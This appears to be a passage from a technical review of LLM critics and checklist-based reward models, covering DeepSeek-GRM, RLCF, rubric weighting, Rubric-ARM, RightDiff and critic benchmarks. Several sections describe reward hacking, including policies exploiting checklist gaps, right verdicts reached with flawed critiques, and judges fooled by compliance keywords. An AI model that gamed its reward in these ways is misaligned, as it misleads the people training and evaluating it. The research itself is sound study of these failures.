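A training run has hundreds of thousands of requests, too many for people to write a fitting principle for each. Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write its own principles for each request.

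The researchers began with a small experiment on untrained models. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times for each comparison, and they kept the principles that had led to the right verdict. They then tested GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma-2-27B with no principles, with principles each model wrote itself, and with the filtered GPT-4o principles. Chat Hard is RewardBench's hard chat category, and IFEval is a part of PPE that tests whether responses follow precise instructions.

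| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. Gemma's own principles helped it on Chat Hard but not on IFEval. The filtered principles helped both models on both tests, and Liu and colleagues conclude that proper principles improve judgments. But the filter used the correct answers to the test comparisons, so some principles may have survived because they happened to favour the right response. A critic can't filter its principles this way on a new comparison, where the correct answer is unknown. Even with this advantage, GPT-4o improved by only 1.7 points on Chat Hard.

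### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to write principles

DeepSeek-GRM's prompt lists four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The critic must then add criteria for the particular request, weight them, analyse the responses and score each one from 1 to 10. When one user asked for an exam review in behavioural neuroscience with analogies, the critic gave weights of 30% each to the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject, and 20% each to clarity and appeal. The weights guide the critique, but the critic writes the overall scores itself and no program calculates them from the weights.

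The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on selected judgments, which the researchers collected as follows:

1. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, reads a request and its responses and judges them three times, writing new principles and a new critique each time.
2. The researchers reject every judgment that ends in the wrong verdict. If all three are right, they discard the whole comparison as too easy.
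3. Many comparisons are too hard for the model to judge correctly in a few attempts. The researchers therefore also use hinted sampling, in which the prompt names the best response and the model writes one judgment. They keep it if its verdict is right.

The critiques in hinted judgments sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems. The same risk applies to o3's corrected critiques for RM-R1. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on 186,000 selected judgments, both hinted and unhinted, mixed with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

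In the second stage, the critic generates its own principles and critiques for 237,000 further examples and learns through GRPO, with four judgments in each group. For a request with two or more responses, the reward is

+1 if the best response gets a higher score than every other response

−1 otherwise

The reward doesn't depend on the order of the remaining responses or the quality of the principles, so training reinforces a poor principle if the verdict is right. The researchers tried four KL coefficients and found the largest, 0.08, to be the most stable. With very small coefficients, the critic's performance collapsed on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat in RewardBench.

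The next table gives average scores over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE. The scalar baseline started from the same Gemma model and was trained on the second-stage data compatible with it.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 |
| Without writing principles | 67.5 |
| First training stage only | 68.8 |
| Second stage without the selected judgments | 68.7 |
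| Vote of 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| Vote of 32, filtered by a meta-critic | 72.8 |
| Scalar baseline | 68.6 |

Having the critic write principles raised its scores by 2.4 points on average, with a gain of 4.0 points on RewardBench and less than 2 on each of the other tests. This is the most direct evidence that a critic's own principles improve its verdicts, but the effect is modest. Adding rubrics to RM-R1's prompt helped even less. As with longer critiques, some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

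Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-GRM's principles to GPT-4o, which then scored 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval. Both scores are slightly higher than with the filtered principles, and this time the correct answers weren't used. The trained critic had evidently learned to write principles that another model could use. But it writes them after reading the responses, so they can reflect its opinion of those responses. In the ice example, applying a principle about explaining the molecular lattice would almost amount to choosing Response A.

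The hinted judgments helped somewhat despite their shortcuts. Removing them lowered the first-stage model's average from 68.8 to 68.0, while removing the unhinted ones instead lowered it to 67.4.

### Voting and the meta-critic

DeepSeek-GRM votes by adding up the scores from several judgments of the same responses. It writes new principles for each judgment, and the researchers shuffle the responses each time so that a preference for one position doesn't affect every judgment in the same way.

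One of their examples concerns a JavaScript function for a number sequence. Response 2 is right, and Response 1 adds a term that doesn't belong. The first judgment wrongly reported an error in both and gave each 8 points. The next two found the error only in Response 1 and favoured Response 2 by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. The totals were 27 for Response 2 and 20 for Response 1.

The voting can also include a filter. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar meta-critic, which they call a meta RM, to predict whether a judgment's verdict is right. Its inputs are the request, the responses, the principles and the critique. They then discard the half of the judgments with the lowest meta-critic scores and add up the rest. In the JavaScript example, the faulty first judgment scored −15.8, while the other two scored 1.3 and 1.7.

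Most of the gain from voting came from the first eight votes. Single judgments sampled with some randomness averaged 67.9, eight votes scored 70.6, and 32 votes scored 71.0. But a single judgment scored 69.9 when the researchers turned off the randomness, so generating 32 times as much text added only 1.1 points. With the meta-critic, eight votes scored 72.0 and 32 scored 72.8.

Compared with one judgment without randomness, eight votes added 0.7 points for the full critic and 0.5 for the version that writes no principles. This small difference gives little support to the researchers' view that voting helps partly because the principles vary and each may capture a different point of view.

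The meta-critic was trained on whether verdicts were right, so it may have learned to recognise good responses as well as sound critiques. When the researchers kept only the judgment it rated highest out of 32, the score on PPE's correctness questions rose from 60.4 to 65.2, close to the scalar baseline's 66.7. On RMB, where that baseline is weak, the score fell from 69.7 to 65.2. Both changes would be expected if the meta-critic works partly as a second, scalar judge of the responses.

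Liu and colleagues argue that extra judgments can substitute for a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter critic scored 88.5 by voting over 32 judgments, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with one. But the larger version was trained on only 50,000 selected judgments, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would perform with the full training.

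### A good principle still has to be applied

On PPE's correctness questions, the scalar baseline beat DeepSeek-GRM 66.7 to 59.8. The gap was widest on code, where the critic scored 50.1, the same as guessing, and the scalar model scored 68.8. When the researchers gave the critic a reference answer, its score on the correctness questions rose to 91.6. Evidently the critic could compare a response with a correct answer but often couldn't work out the answer itself, and a principle such as "the code must be correct" doesn't help with that.

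Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from each benchmark and reached a similar conclusion. In most cases the principles were appropriate, but the critic failed to apply them to complex or specialised material, or to tasks such as counting. It sometimes gave the principles unsuitable weights.

In one example judged by DeepSeek-GRM, a user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer are wrong. Response 1 admits that it has no live data, while Response 2 supplies new prices. DeepSeek-GRM reasonably gave the accuracy of the prices the highest weight, 30%. It then praised Response 2 for accuracy, though it could not check the numbers. It still preferred Response 1 overall. The benchmark counts that choice as an error, but many readers would agree with it.

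The scalar baseline picked the least harmful of several responses in RMB only 33.6% of the time, against 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. Written criteria may help most where the standard is unclear and the facts are easy to see, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

### What changed in 2026

Several newer methods address weaknesses in DeepSeek-GRM's method. In *ReflectRM* (2026), the critic replaces the meta-critic by reviewing its own analyses in a second stage and combining the reliable ones. *ConsistRM* (2026) removes the need for preference labels by training the critic on the consistency of its own outputs. The risk is that this training reinforces mistakes the critic makes consistently.

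*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) directly trains the steps that lead to the verdict. Its critic, STEP-GRM, writes several criteria for a comparison, labels each as a win for Response A, a win for Response B or a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. It first learns to imitate a stronger model's evaluations. It then trains on its own evaluations, with one training signal for its choice of criteria and another for its decision on each criterion. Allowing ties matters because many criteria don't separate the two responses. In the ice example, both responses name the right cause, so a criterion about the cause should favour neither.

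Critics' reasoning had become longer, often with the help of rubrics or checklists. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) argues that the best way to reason depends on the task, so critics should not use the same structure for every request.

Developers can also infer the principles behind preference labels. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes prompts for this. In one, a model decides which of two texts better follows each proposed principle. In another, a judge receives the finished list of principles and chooses between two responses, answering with a single letter. This approach may recover standards that nobody wrote down when collecting the labels. However, a judge that guesses well from general quality could make a poor list look accurate. RABench and PrincipleBench have the same problem.

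### Do critics follow principles that go against their habits?

In ordinary use, language models seem to apply written principles about as consistently as people do. For *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), 162 people compared responses that a language model had also judged by the same principles. Depending on the test, individual people agreed with the majority of the others 52.2% to 73.0% of the time, and the model agreed with the majority 73.0% to 78.9% of the time. The model preferred responses from the researchers' own method somewhat more often than the majority of people did, in 91.3% of comparisons against 85.3%.

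A critic's agreement with human judgments doesn't show whether it followed the principles or just tends to favour the responses people generally prefer. To test this, an experimenter can keep the same two responses and replace the principle with one that favours the other response. A critic that follows the principles it is given should then change its verdict.

The RewardAnything team came close to this test when it varied the weight given to length and accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench. The critic scored 82.5% when instructed to consider only accuracy and much lower when length and accuracy had equal weight, so its verdicts depended on the principle. The researchers interpret the lower score as confusion caused by unclear priorities, but their equal-weight principle also described the worst responses as "short and concise", and the correct response in a hard pair is usually the shorter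 one. A critic that rejected the correct response may therefore have been following the principle, but the benchmark would still mark the critic wrong because the labels don't change with the principle.

*RMGAP* changes the user's request instead. For each of four responses written in different styles, it includes a realistic prompt that makes that response the most suitable without naming the style. A reward model that always prefers, say, long and formal answers will fail on some of the prompts. The model has to infer which style the user would prefer, which is harder than following a stated principle.

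Surface features can also mislead a language model that has been given principles to apply. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) asked language models to assess scenarios against two principles of the UK's financial regulator. One is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers. On this principle, a 120-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74% to 27% when the texts were full of compliance keywords. Only 28 of the benchmark's 168 scenarios were adversarial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 47 points.

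A judge should also give the same verdict when a principle is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a way to test this in judges that assess the safety of AI agents. The test rewrites the safety policy, certifies that the new version is equivalent, and counts how many more verdicts change than when the same judge is simply run again.

The clearest evidence that judges don't always follow instructions comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), in which language models had to mark answers to factual questions against a supplied reference. The researchers sometimes replaced the reference with one that contradicted what the models had learned. The models often relied on their training anyway, and the usual changes to the prompt helped only a little. Learned facts may be harder to override than a preference for long answers, so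 the result might not carry over fully to principles. The paper suggests fine-tuning judges on examples in which the right verdict requires them to disregard what they have learned.

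## How do checklists turn criticism into a reward?

A person or, more often, a language model first writes a checklist of criteria for a prompt. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions into a single number, which is the reward.

### Scoring a response item by item

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

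reward = (sum of w × s over all items) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is an item's weight, and s is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. An item that describes a fault has a negative weight, and a total below 0 counts as 0. The division puts the scores for all prompts on the same scale, however many items their checklists have.

The ice question shows how the weights can determine the outcome. Suppose its checklist had a fourth item that only Response A meets.

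| Item | Response A | Response B | Strict weights | Generous weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses at most 20 words | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Says that ice is less dense than water | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gives the cause | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Describes how the molecules arrange themselves | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With the strict weights, A scores 2.3 / 3.3, or about 0.70, and B scores 3.0 / 3.3, or about 0.91. With the generous weights, A scores higher than B, even though the judge's decisions about each response are unchanged.

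The author of a checklist often sets the weights, but we can also learn about them from people's choices. In the ice example, someone who prefers B must care more about the word limit than about the molecules, because the other two items cancel out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses this idea to narrow the possible weights for 80 evaluators, using one to eight of each person's comparisons. Sometimes no set of weights fits all of a person's comparisons, so a weighted sum can't represent their judgments.

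Checklist items with equal weights don't always influence the reward equally. Some judges give each item a score from 0 to 100. If two responses score 95 and 5 on the word limit but 70 and 55 on clarity, the word limit contributes six times as much as clarity to the difference in reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that such imbalances arise even when the judge correctly separates responses that meet a criterion from those that don't.

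A weighted sum also lets a response make up for a serious failure by meeting easier items. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The dosing formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe initial dose is about 150. Applying the formula and recommending the safe dose have weights of 5 each, using the patient's data has a weight of 3, and failing to mention the risk of overcorrection has a weight of −1. The positive weights add up to 22.

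One response could apply the formula to the patient's data and recommend all 780 mEq, while another reads only "Give about 150 mEq." The first response is dangerous but would earn 7 / 22, while the second is safe and would earn 4 / 22. Doubling the weight of the safe dose would rank the safe response higher. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests another solution, which is to group several items and award their points only if the response meets all of them.

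### Checking items with a judge and a program

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) to make models better at following instructions. Each checklist item is meant to be a yes-or-no question about one aspect of the response.

The easiest way to get such a list is to ask a language model to extract it from the prompt, but the result may mostly repeat the prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had four small models write responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways a response could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers made checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

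The same Qwen model judged the responses, scoring each checklist item from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce random variation. Language models are poor at checking some simple properties of text, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times. The Qwen model therefore wrote a short program to check such an item, but only when it was highly confident that a program could do so exactly. The program returned 0 or 100, and the researchers averaged this with the judge's score.

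One of their examples shows why they kept both. The prompt asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one of the two responses is a jumble of several languages. The program gave both responses 100, and so did the Qwen model when it judged them without a checklist. With the checklist, Qwen gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

RLCF uses the rewards to choose training examples. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes two responses to each prompt, and the response with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO. They compared RLCF with other ways of choosing the preferred response:

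| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a scalar model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, a scalar model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

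The first three benchmarks test whether responses meet specific requirements. The FollowBench figure is the share of cases in which the response meets every requirement. The last two benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to a GPT-4 model's on general requests, and the AlpacaEval figure corrects for length.

RLCF was the only method that improved all five scores. The judge without a checklist is the most useful comparison, because it was the same Qwen model with almost the same prompt, and the researchers again averaged 25 scores. The checklist version beat it by 3.4 points on IFEval and 8.0 on InFoBench, although the programs contributed to this. (The FollowBench score for the judge without a checklist is doubtful, since the paper prints the same figures for another baseline at the three hardest levels.)

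How the checklists were made also mattered. Lists extracted directly from the prompt raised FollowBench only to 72.8 and slightly lowered IFEval. RLCF worked less well on a base model that had not yet been trained to chat. On that model, RLCF scored 51.7 on FollowBench, while imitating WildChat responses scored 55.8.

Skywork was better than RLCF on both general benchmarks. It also agreed with preference labels more often, scoring 89.9% on RewardBench's hard chat category and 93.0% on safety, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for the checklists. Yet training with Skywork made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a policy to attend to the whole instruction, while other rewards may let it attend to only parts of it.

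Grading the pairs took almost four days on eight H100 processors. Averaging five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Giving the judge the whole list at once

Judging each item separately means running the judge many times for one response. The alternative is to show the judge the whole checklist and ask for a single score, leaving it to weigh the items. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum of separate item scores explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation is much like giving a critic a set of principles, except that the criteria are specific to one prompt.

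The researchers compared the two methods on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. For each prompt, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a checklist, with seven or eight items on average. It labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the weighted sum, the researchers converted these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They phrased pitfalls positively, for example "avoids misinformation", so that a response earned points by meeting them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy using GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt and rewards from GPT-4o-mini.

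The single score gave the best results overall. It improved the policy's score over the main baseline, in which the same judge scored from 1 to 10 without a checklist. The relative gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. A fixed list of general criteria such as "response is concise", used for every prompt, did worse than checklists written for each prompt.

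HealthBench may overstate the method's benefit, because its official scores also come from checklists and GPT-4o-mini was used both to train the policies and to grade them. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

The reference answers also deserve some of the credit. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

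| What the judge used for its single score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

A checklist or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points. Turning the reference answer into a checklist added another four. Checklists written by a language model did about as well as those written by people, as long as the model had the reference answer.

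The importance labels seemed to contribute nothing. Policies scored 38.8% when the researchers removed the labels and 37.2% when they kept them, a difference small enough to be chance. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly held the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed, changed only how it combined them, and found no alternative that helped consistently. Weights can reverse a close ranking, as in the ice example, but most responses probably differ on enough items for the choice of criteria to matter more.

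### Splitting coarse items and removing duplicates

Poorly chosen criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, report that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used checklists it had written from the prompt alone. Checklists it wrote after also seeing sample responses raised its accuracy to 66.8%.

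Shen and colleagues, at Meta, blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. If nearly every response is "clear" and "relevant", those items can't separate a correct response from an incorrect one. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, splits such items into narrower ones:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a checklist.
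2. If more than two of the eight responses meet an item, the model splits it into more specific items.
3. A filter removes any new item that favours a response from the weak Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. Another removes items that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The process stops after the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the lists grew from 7.4 items to about 20 on average. The method uses no preference labels and relies instead on the assumption that a good criterion should favour the stronger model. It could therefore remove a sound criterion whenever the weaker model happens to do better.

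The reason for removing duplicates is that they count the same evidence twice. The researchers derive a limit on the probability of a wrong verdict, which in simplified form is

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp( −½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw) )

Here w contains the weights, and μ measures how strongly each item tends to favour the better response. Σ describes how much the items' errors vary and how strongly they are correlated. A larger fraction means a lower limit. With four equally useful items and equal weights, the fraction is four times as large as for one item if their errors are independent, but only 1.6 times as large if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

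The method therefore gives less weight to items that tend to agree. It estimates the correlation matrix Σ from unlabelled responses and sets the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones. If two items have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench and on the human preference part of PPE.

| Checklist | JudgeBench | PPE |
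|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Recursive decomposition, correlation-adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The JudgeBench test had only 350 pairs, so the last two rows differ by about three pairs. *From Structure to Validity* tried the same adjusted weights and found no consistent benefit.

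Much of the JudgeBench gain also depended on sample responses from Gemini. The full method reached 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini, but only 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. Gemini may have solved more of the JudgeBench questions, in which case its responses could have guided the checklist towards the right answer, much as the reference answers did for Gunjal and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues also used the checklists to train policies. They report that the reward of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy rose by about 160%, compared with 10–20% for other checklist methods. But each method's reward came from its own checklists, so these percentages don't measure the same thing. Scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence. On the hard part of HealthBench, the researchers report that the same model gained 5.5 points in accuracy and 12.5 in completeness.

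### Training the checklist writer and the judge together

With preference labels, developers can train the model that writes the checklists. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8-billion-parameter models, a writer and a judge. The writer reads only the prompt and produces a checklist. The judge reads the prompt, two responses and the checklist, explains how the responses do on each item, and then makes the overall choice between them itself, without a weighted sum.

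Nobody has labelled the checklists as good or bad, so the writer learns from the judge's success. Both models first imitate synthetic examples. Training then alternates between two phases:

- The writer stays fixed while the judge trains with GRPO. The judge earns a reward for a verdict that matches the preference label, plus a smaller incentive to address every item in the required format.
- The judge stays fixed while the writer trains. A checklist earns 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict with it and 0 otherwise.

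Suppose B is labelled as better in the ice example. A checklist that includes the word limit should lead the judge to choose B and earn a reward of 1, while one that omits it may lead the judge to choose A and earn 0.

The judge trains first because the writer's reward depends on it. A weak judge may reach the wrong verdict even with a good checklist, which makes the writer's reward noisy. Reversing the order lowered Rubric-ARM's average over ten tests from 74.8 to 72.4. About 70% of that loss came from one test of precise instructions, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4, so the order seems to matter mainly for tasks of that kind.

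The same Qwen model without training, prompted to write a checklist and then judge, averaged 58.9. Rubric-RM, an earlier system trained by imitation alone, reached 70.1. In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Two other critics mishandled the word "war": one reached no decision, and the other preferred a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first checklist item required the response to address thumb wars directly, and its judge chose the correct response.

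These tests focus heavily on instruction following, which suits a checklist writer that sees only the prompt, because it can extract the requirements the prompt states. The questions in JudgeBench usually require the judge to know the answer, which may explain why checklists written from the prompt alone did so much harm there. Xu and colleagues also tested a commercial judge with and without a checklist from another commercial model. The checklist raised the average from 64.9 to 71.3, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs from 89.6% to 79.6%.

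Rubric-ARM has the usual weakness of an outcome reward, since a poor checklist gets a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict anyway, perhaps by ignoring the checklist. Still, its preference judgments were useful for training. The Qwen policy that Viswanathan and colleagues had used scored 80.4 on IFEval and 57.8 on Arena-Hard after DPO with Rubric-ARM, compared with 78.6 and 54.6 with RLCF.

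### Deriving criteria from the differences between two responses

A writer that sees only the prompt can't know what will separate a particular pair of responses. If both keep to the word limit, an item about length is useless, and the choice may turn on a factual error that no one anticipated. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, therefore train a critic to look for the differences first. (This team is separate from the one behind RM-R1.)

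RightDiff writes its judgment in four stages. It first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt mentions them. RightDiff then turns the material differences into criteria, labels each criterion as a win for response A, a win for response B or a tie, and weighs these results to reach a verdict.

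Like DeepSeek-GRM, RightDiff writes its criteria after reading the responses, so the criteria may only justify its first impression. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a large Qwen model produce the training examples in separate steps. When it wrote the criteria, it saw the prompt and the list of differences but not the full responses, although the list quoted from both. It never saw the preference label, which the researchers used afterwards to discard examples with the wrong verdict. The trained critic lacks this safeguard because it can see both full responses while writing all four stages.

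RightDiff first imitates 50,000 of these examples and then trains with GRPO on 5,000 further comparisons. Its reward multiplies an outcome reward by a process reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match score / number of reference points)

The reference points are the material differences and criteria from the large model's judgment of the same pair. A meta-critic matches RightDiff's claims to them, at most one claim to each point, and scores each match from 0 to 1. If three of four reference points have matches, scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the process reward is 0.5. A critique with the wrong verdict gets no reward. Even when all the verdicts in a group are right, the rewards can differ, so the group still provides a training signal.

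The researchers compared this reward with an outcome reward alone, using an 8-billion-parameter critic. They counted a correct verdict as a spurious success if the critique didn't match the reference points.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Imitation, then the full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

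The outcome reward slightly improved the RewardBench score but nearly doubled the spurious successes. The full reward reduced them, as expected, since it rewards matching reference points of the same kind. The gain on RM-Bench is more convincing because the preference labels there don't depend on the reference points. A language model generates these points, and the human labels confirm only the verdict they led to.

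*RIGHTDIFF* claims to surpass all open reward models, but its comparison leaves out many of the larger ones. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored higher on both benchmarks. The comparison does show that Rubric-ARM is weak on safety, which its developers did not test. It scored only 59.3% on RewardBench's safety category, while RightDiff scored 86.0%. When RightDiff supplied the preferences for training a Qwen policy, the policy scored 56.4 on Arena-Hard, slightly below the 57.8 that Xu and colleagues report for the same policy trained with Rubric-ARM.

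### Adding criteria during training

A checklist rewards only what its author thought to include. A response to the ice question could insult the user and still earn a reward of 1.0 by meeting every item. The problem grows during training because the checklist is fixed, but the policy changes and can develop faults that the checklist's author didn't foresee. Early in their work, Viswanathan and colleagues found policies that wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They then gave every checklist an item requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone.

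That repair depended on people noticing the problem. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) automates the search for missing criteria. As a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trains with GRPO, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses and extracts criteria that the existing checklist lacks. If one response insults the user and the other doesn't, that difference can become a new item. The checklist can change between updates because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, as long as every response in a group is graded with the same version.

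The researchers tested the policy on a fixed set of checklists that contained none of the new criteria, so it couldn't score well just by satisfying items added during training. It still did better than policies trained on the original human-written checklists alone or on a judge's overall score, on both general and expert prompts.

The model that extracts the criteria can still miss a fault, especially one that all the responses share, because comparing them reveals only their differences. It may also prefer the wrong things. In a table compiled by Xu and colleagues, training with this method raised a policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 55.0%, but its length-corrected score fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. Much of the improvement apparently came from longer responses, which the added criteria did not prevent.

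## How is the quality of a critic measured?

Most benchmarks for critics check only the verdict. Newer tests compare the critique with the reasons people gave for their preference, or use it to revise a response. The most resource-intensive test is to train a policy on the critic's verdicts and see whether the policy improves.

### Does the critic choose the right response?

Verdict accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the critic picks the better response. The original RewardBench became a poor measure of it quite early. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the models were used to train policies.

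*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished requests from real users, so they are unlikely to be in a reward model's training data. In five of the six domains, the model has to pick the one right response among four, so guessing earns 25%. To establish which responses were right, the researchers used programs to check exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", required two language models to agree on factual accuracy, and checked every maths item by hand. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

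*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors. GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong responses, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger author. In one example, the right response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A scalar reward model gave the right response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

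Each RM-Bench response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The hard comparisons are the three in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, Skywork-Reward, a leading scalar model, scored 46.6% on these, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

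JudgeBench has 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, with answers that can be verified. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a 30-billion-parameter critic from Alibaba's Qwen team scores 82.0% on JudgeBench and 87.1% on RM-Bench, which they describe as the best results at the time. NVIDIA's critic comes next on JudgeBench in their table, judging about two fewer pairs correctly.

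The best 2026 figure for RewardBench 2 is less clear. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose training method is called RM-NLHF, measured 83.4% for GPT-5. A scalar model with only 8 billion parameters had already reached 84.1% in the original RewardBench 2 paper, but results from different papers aren't comparable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in the original paper and 71.2% in the RM-NLHF paper. It scored 90.1% in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which made the task much easier by splitting each set of four responses into three pairs and leaving out Ties.

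None of these benchmarks checks the critique, so a spurious success earns full credit.

### How often does a right verdict have a flawed critique?

HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, includes comments in which people explained their choices. RM-NLHF compared these comments with critiques written by several models. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how similar their arguments were, and counted a critique as flawed if the similarity was too low.

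Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a flawed critique in 26.1% of the cases where its verdict was right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.6% and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 in 44.2%. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The critic rightly prefers Response A, but only because it is better structured, and says both responses are factually correct. The human critique rejected Response B for its historical errors.

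The researchers found hardly any such mismatches when the same kinds of model solved maths problems. A faulty solution rarely arrives at the right number, but a faulty critique of two responses can reach the right verdict by chance because there are only two to choose from.

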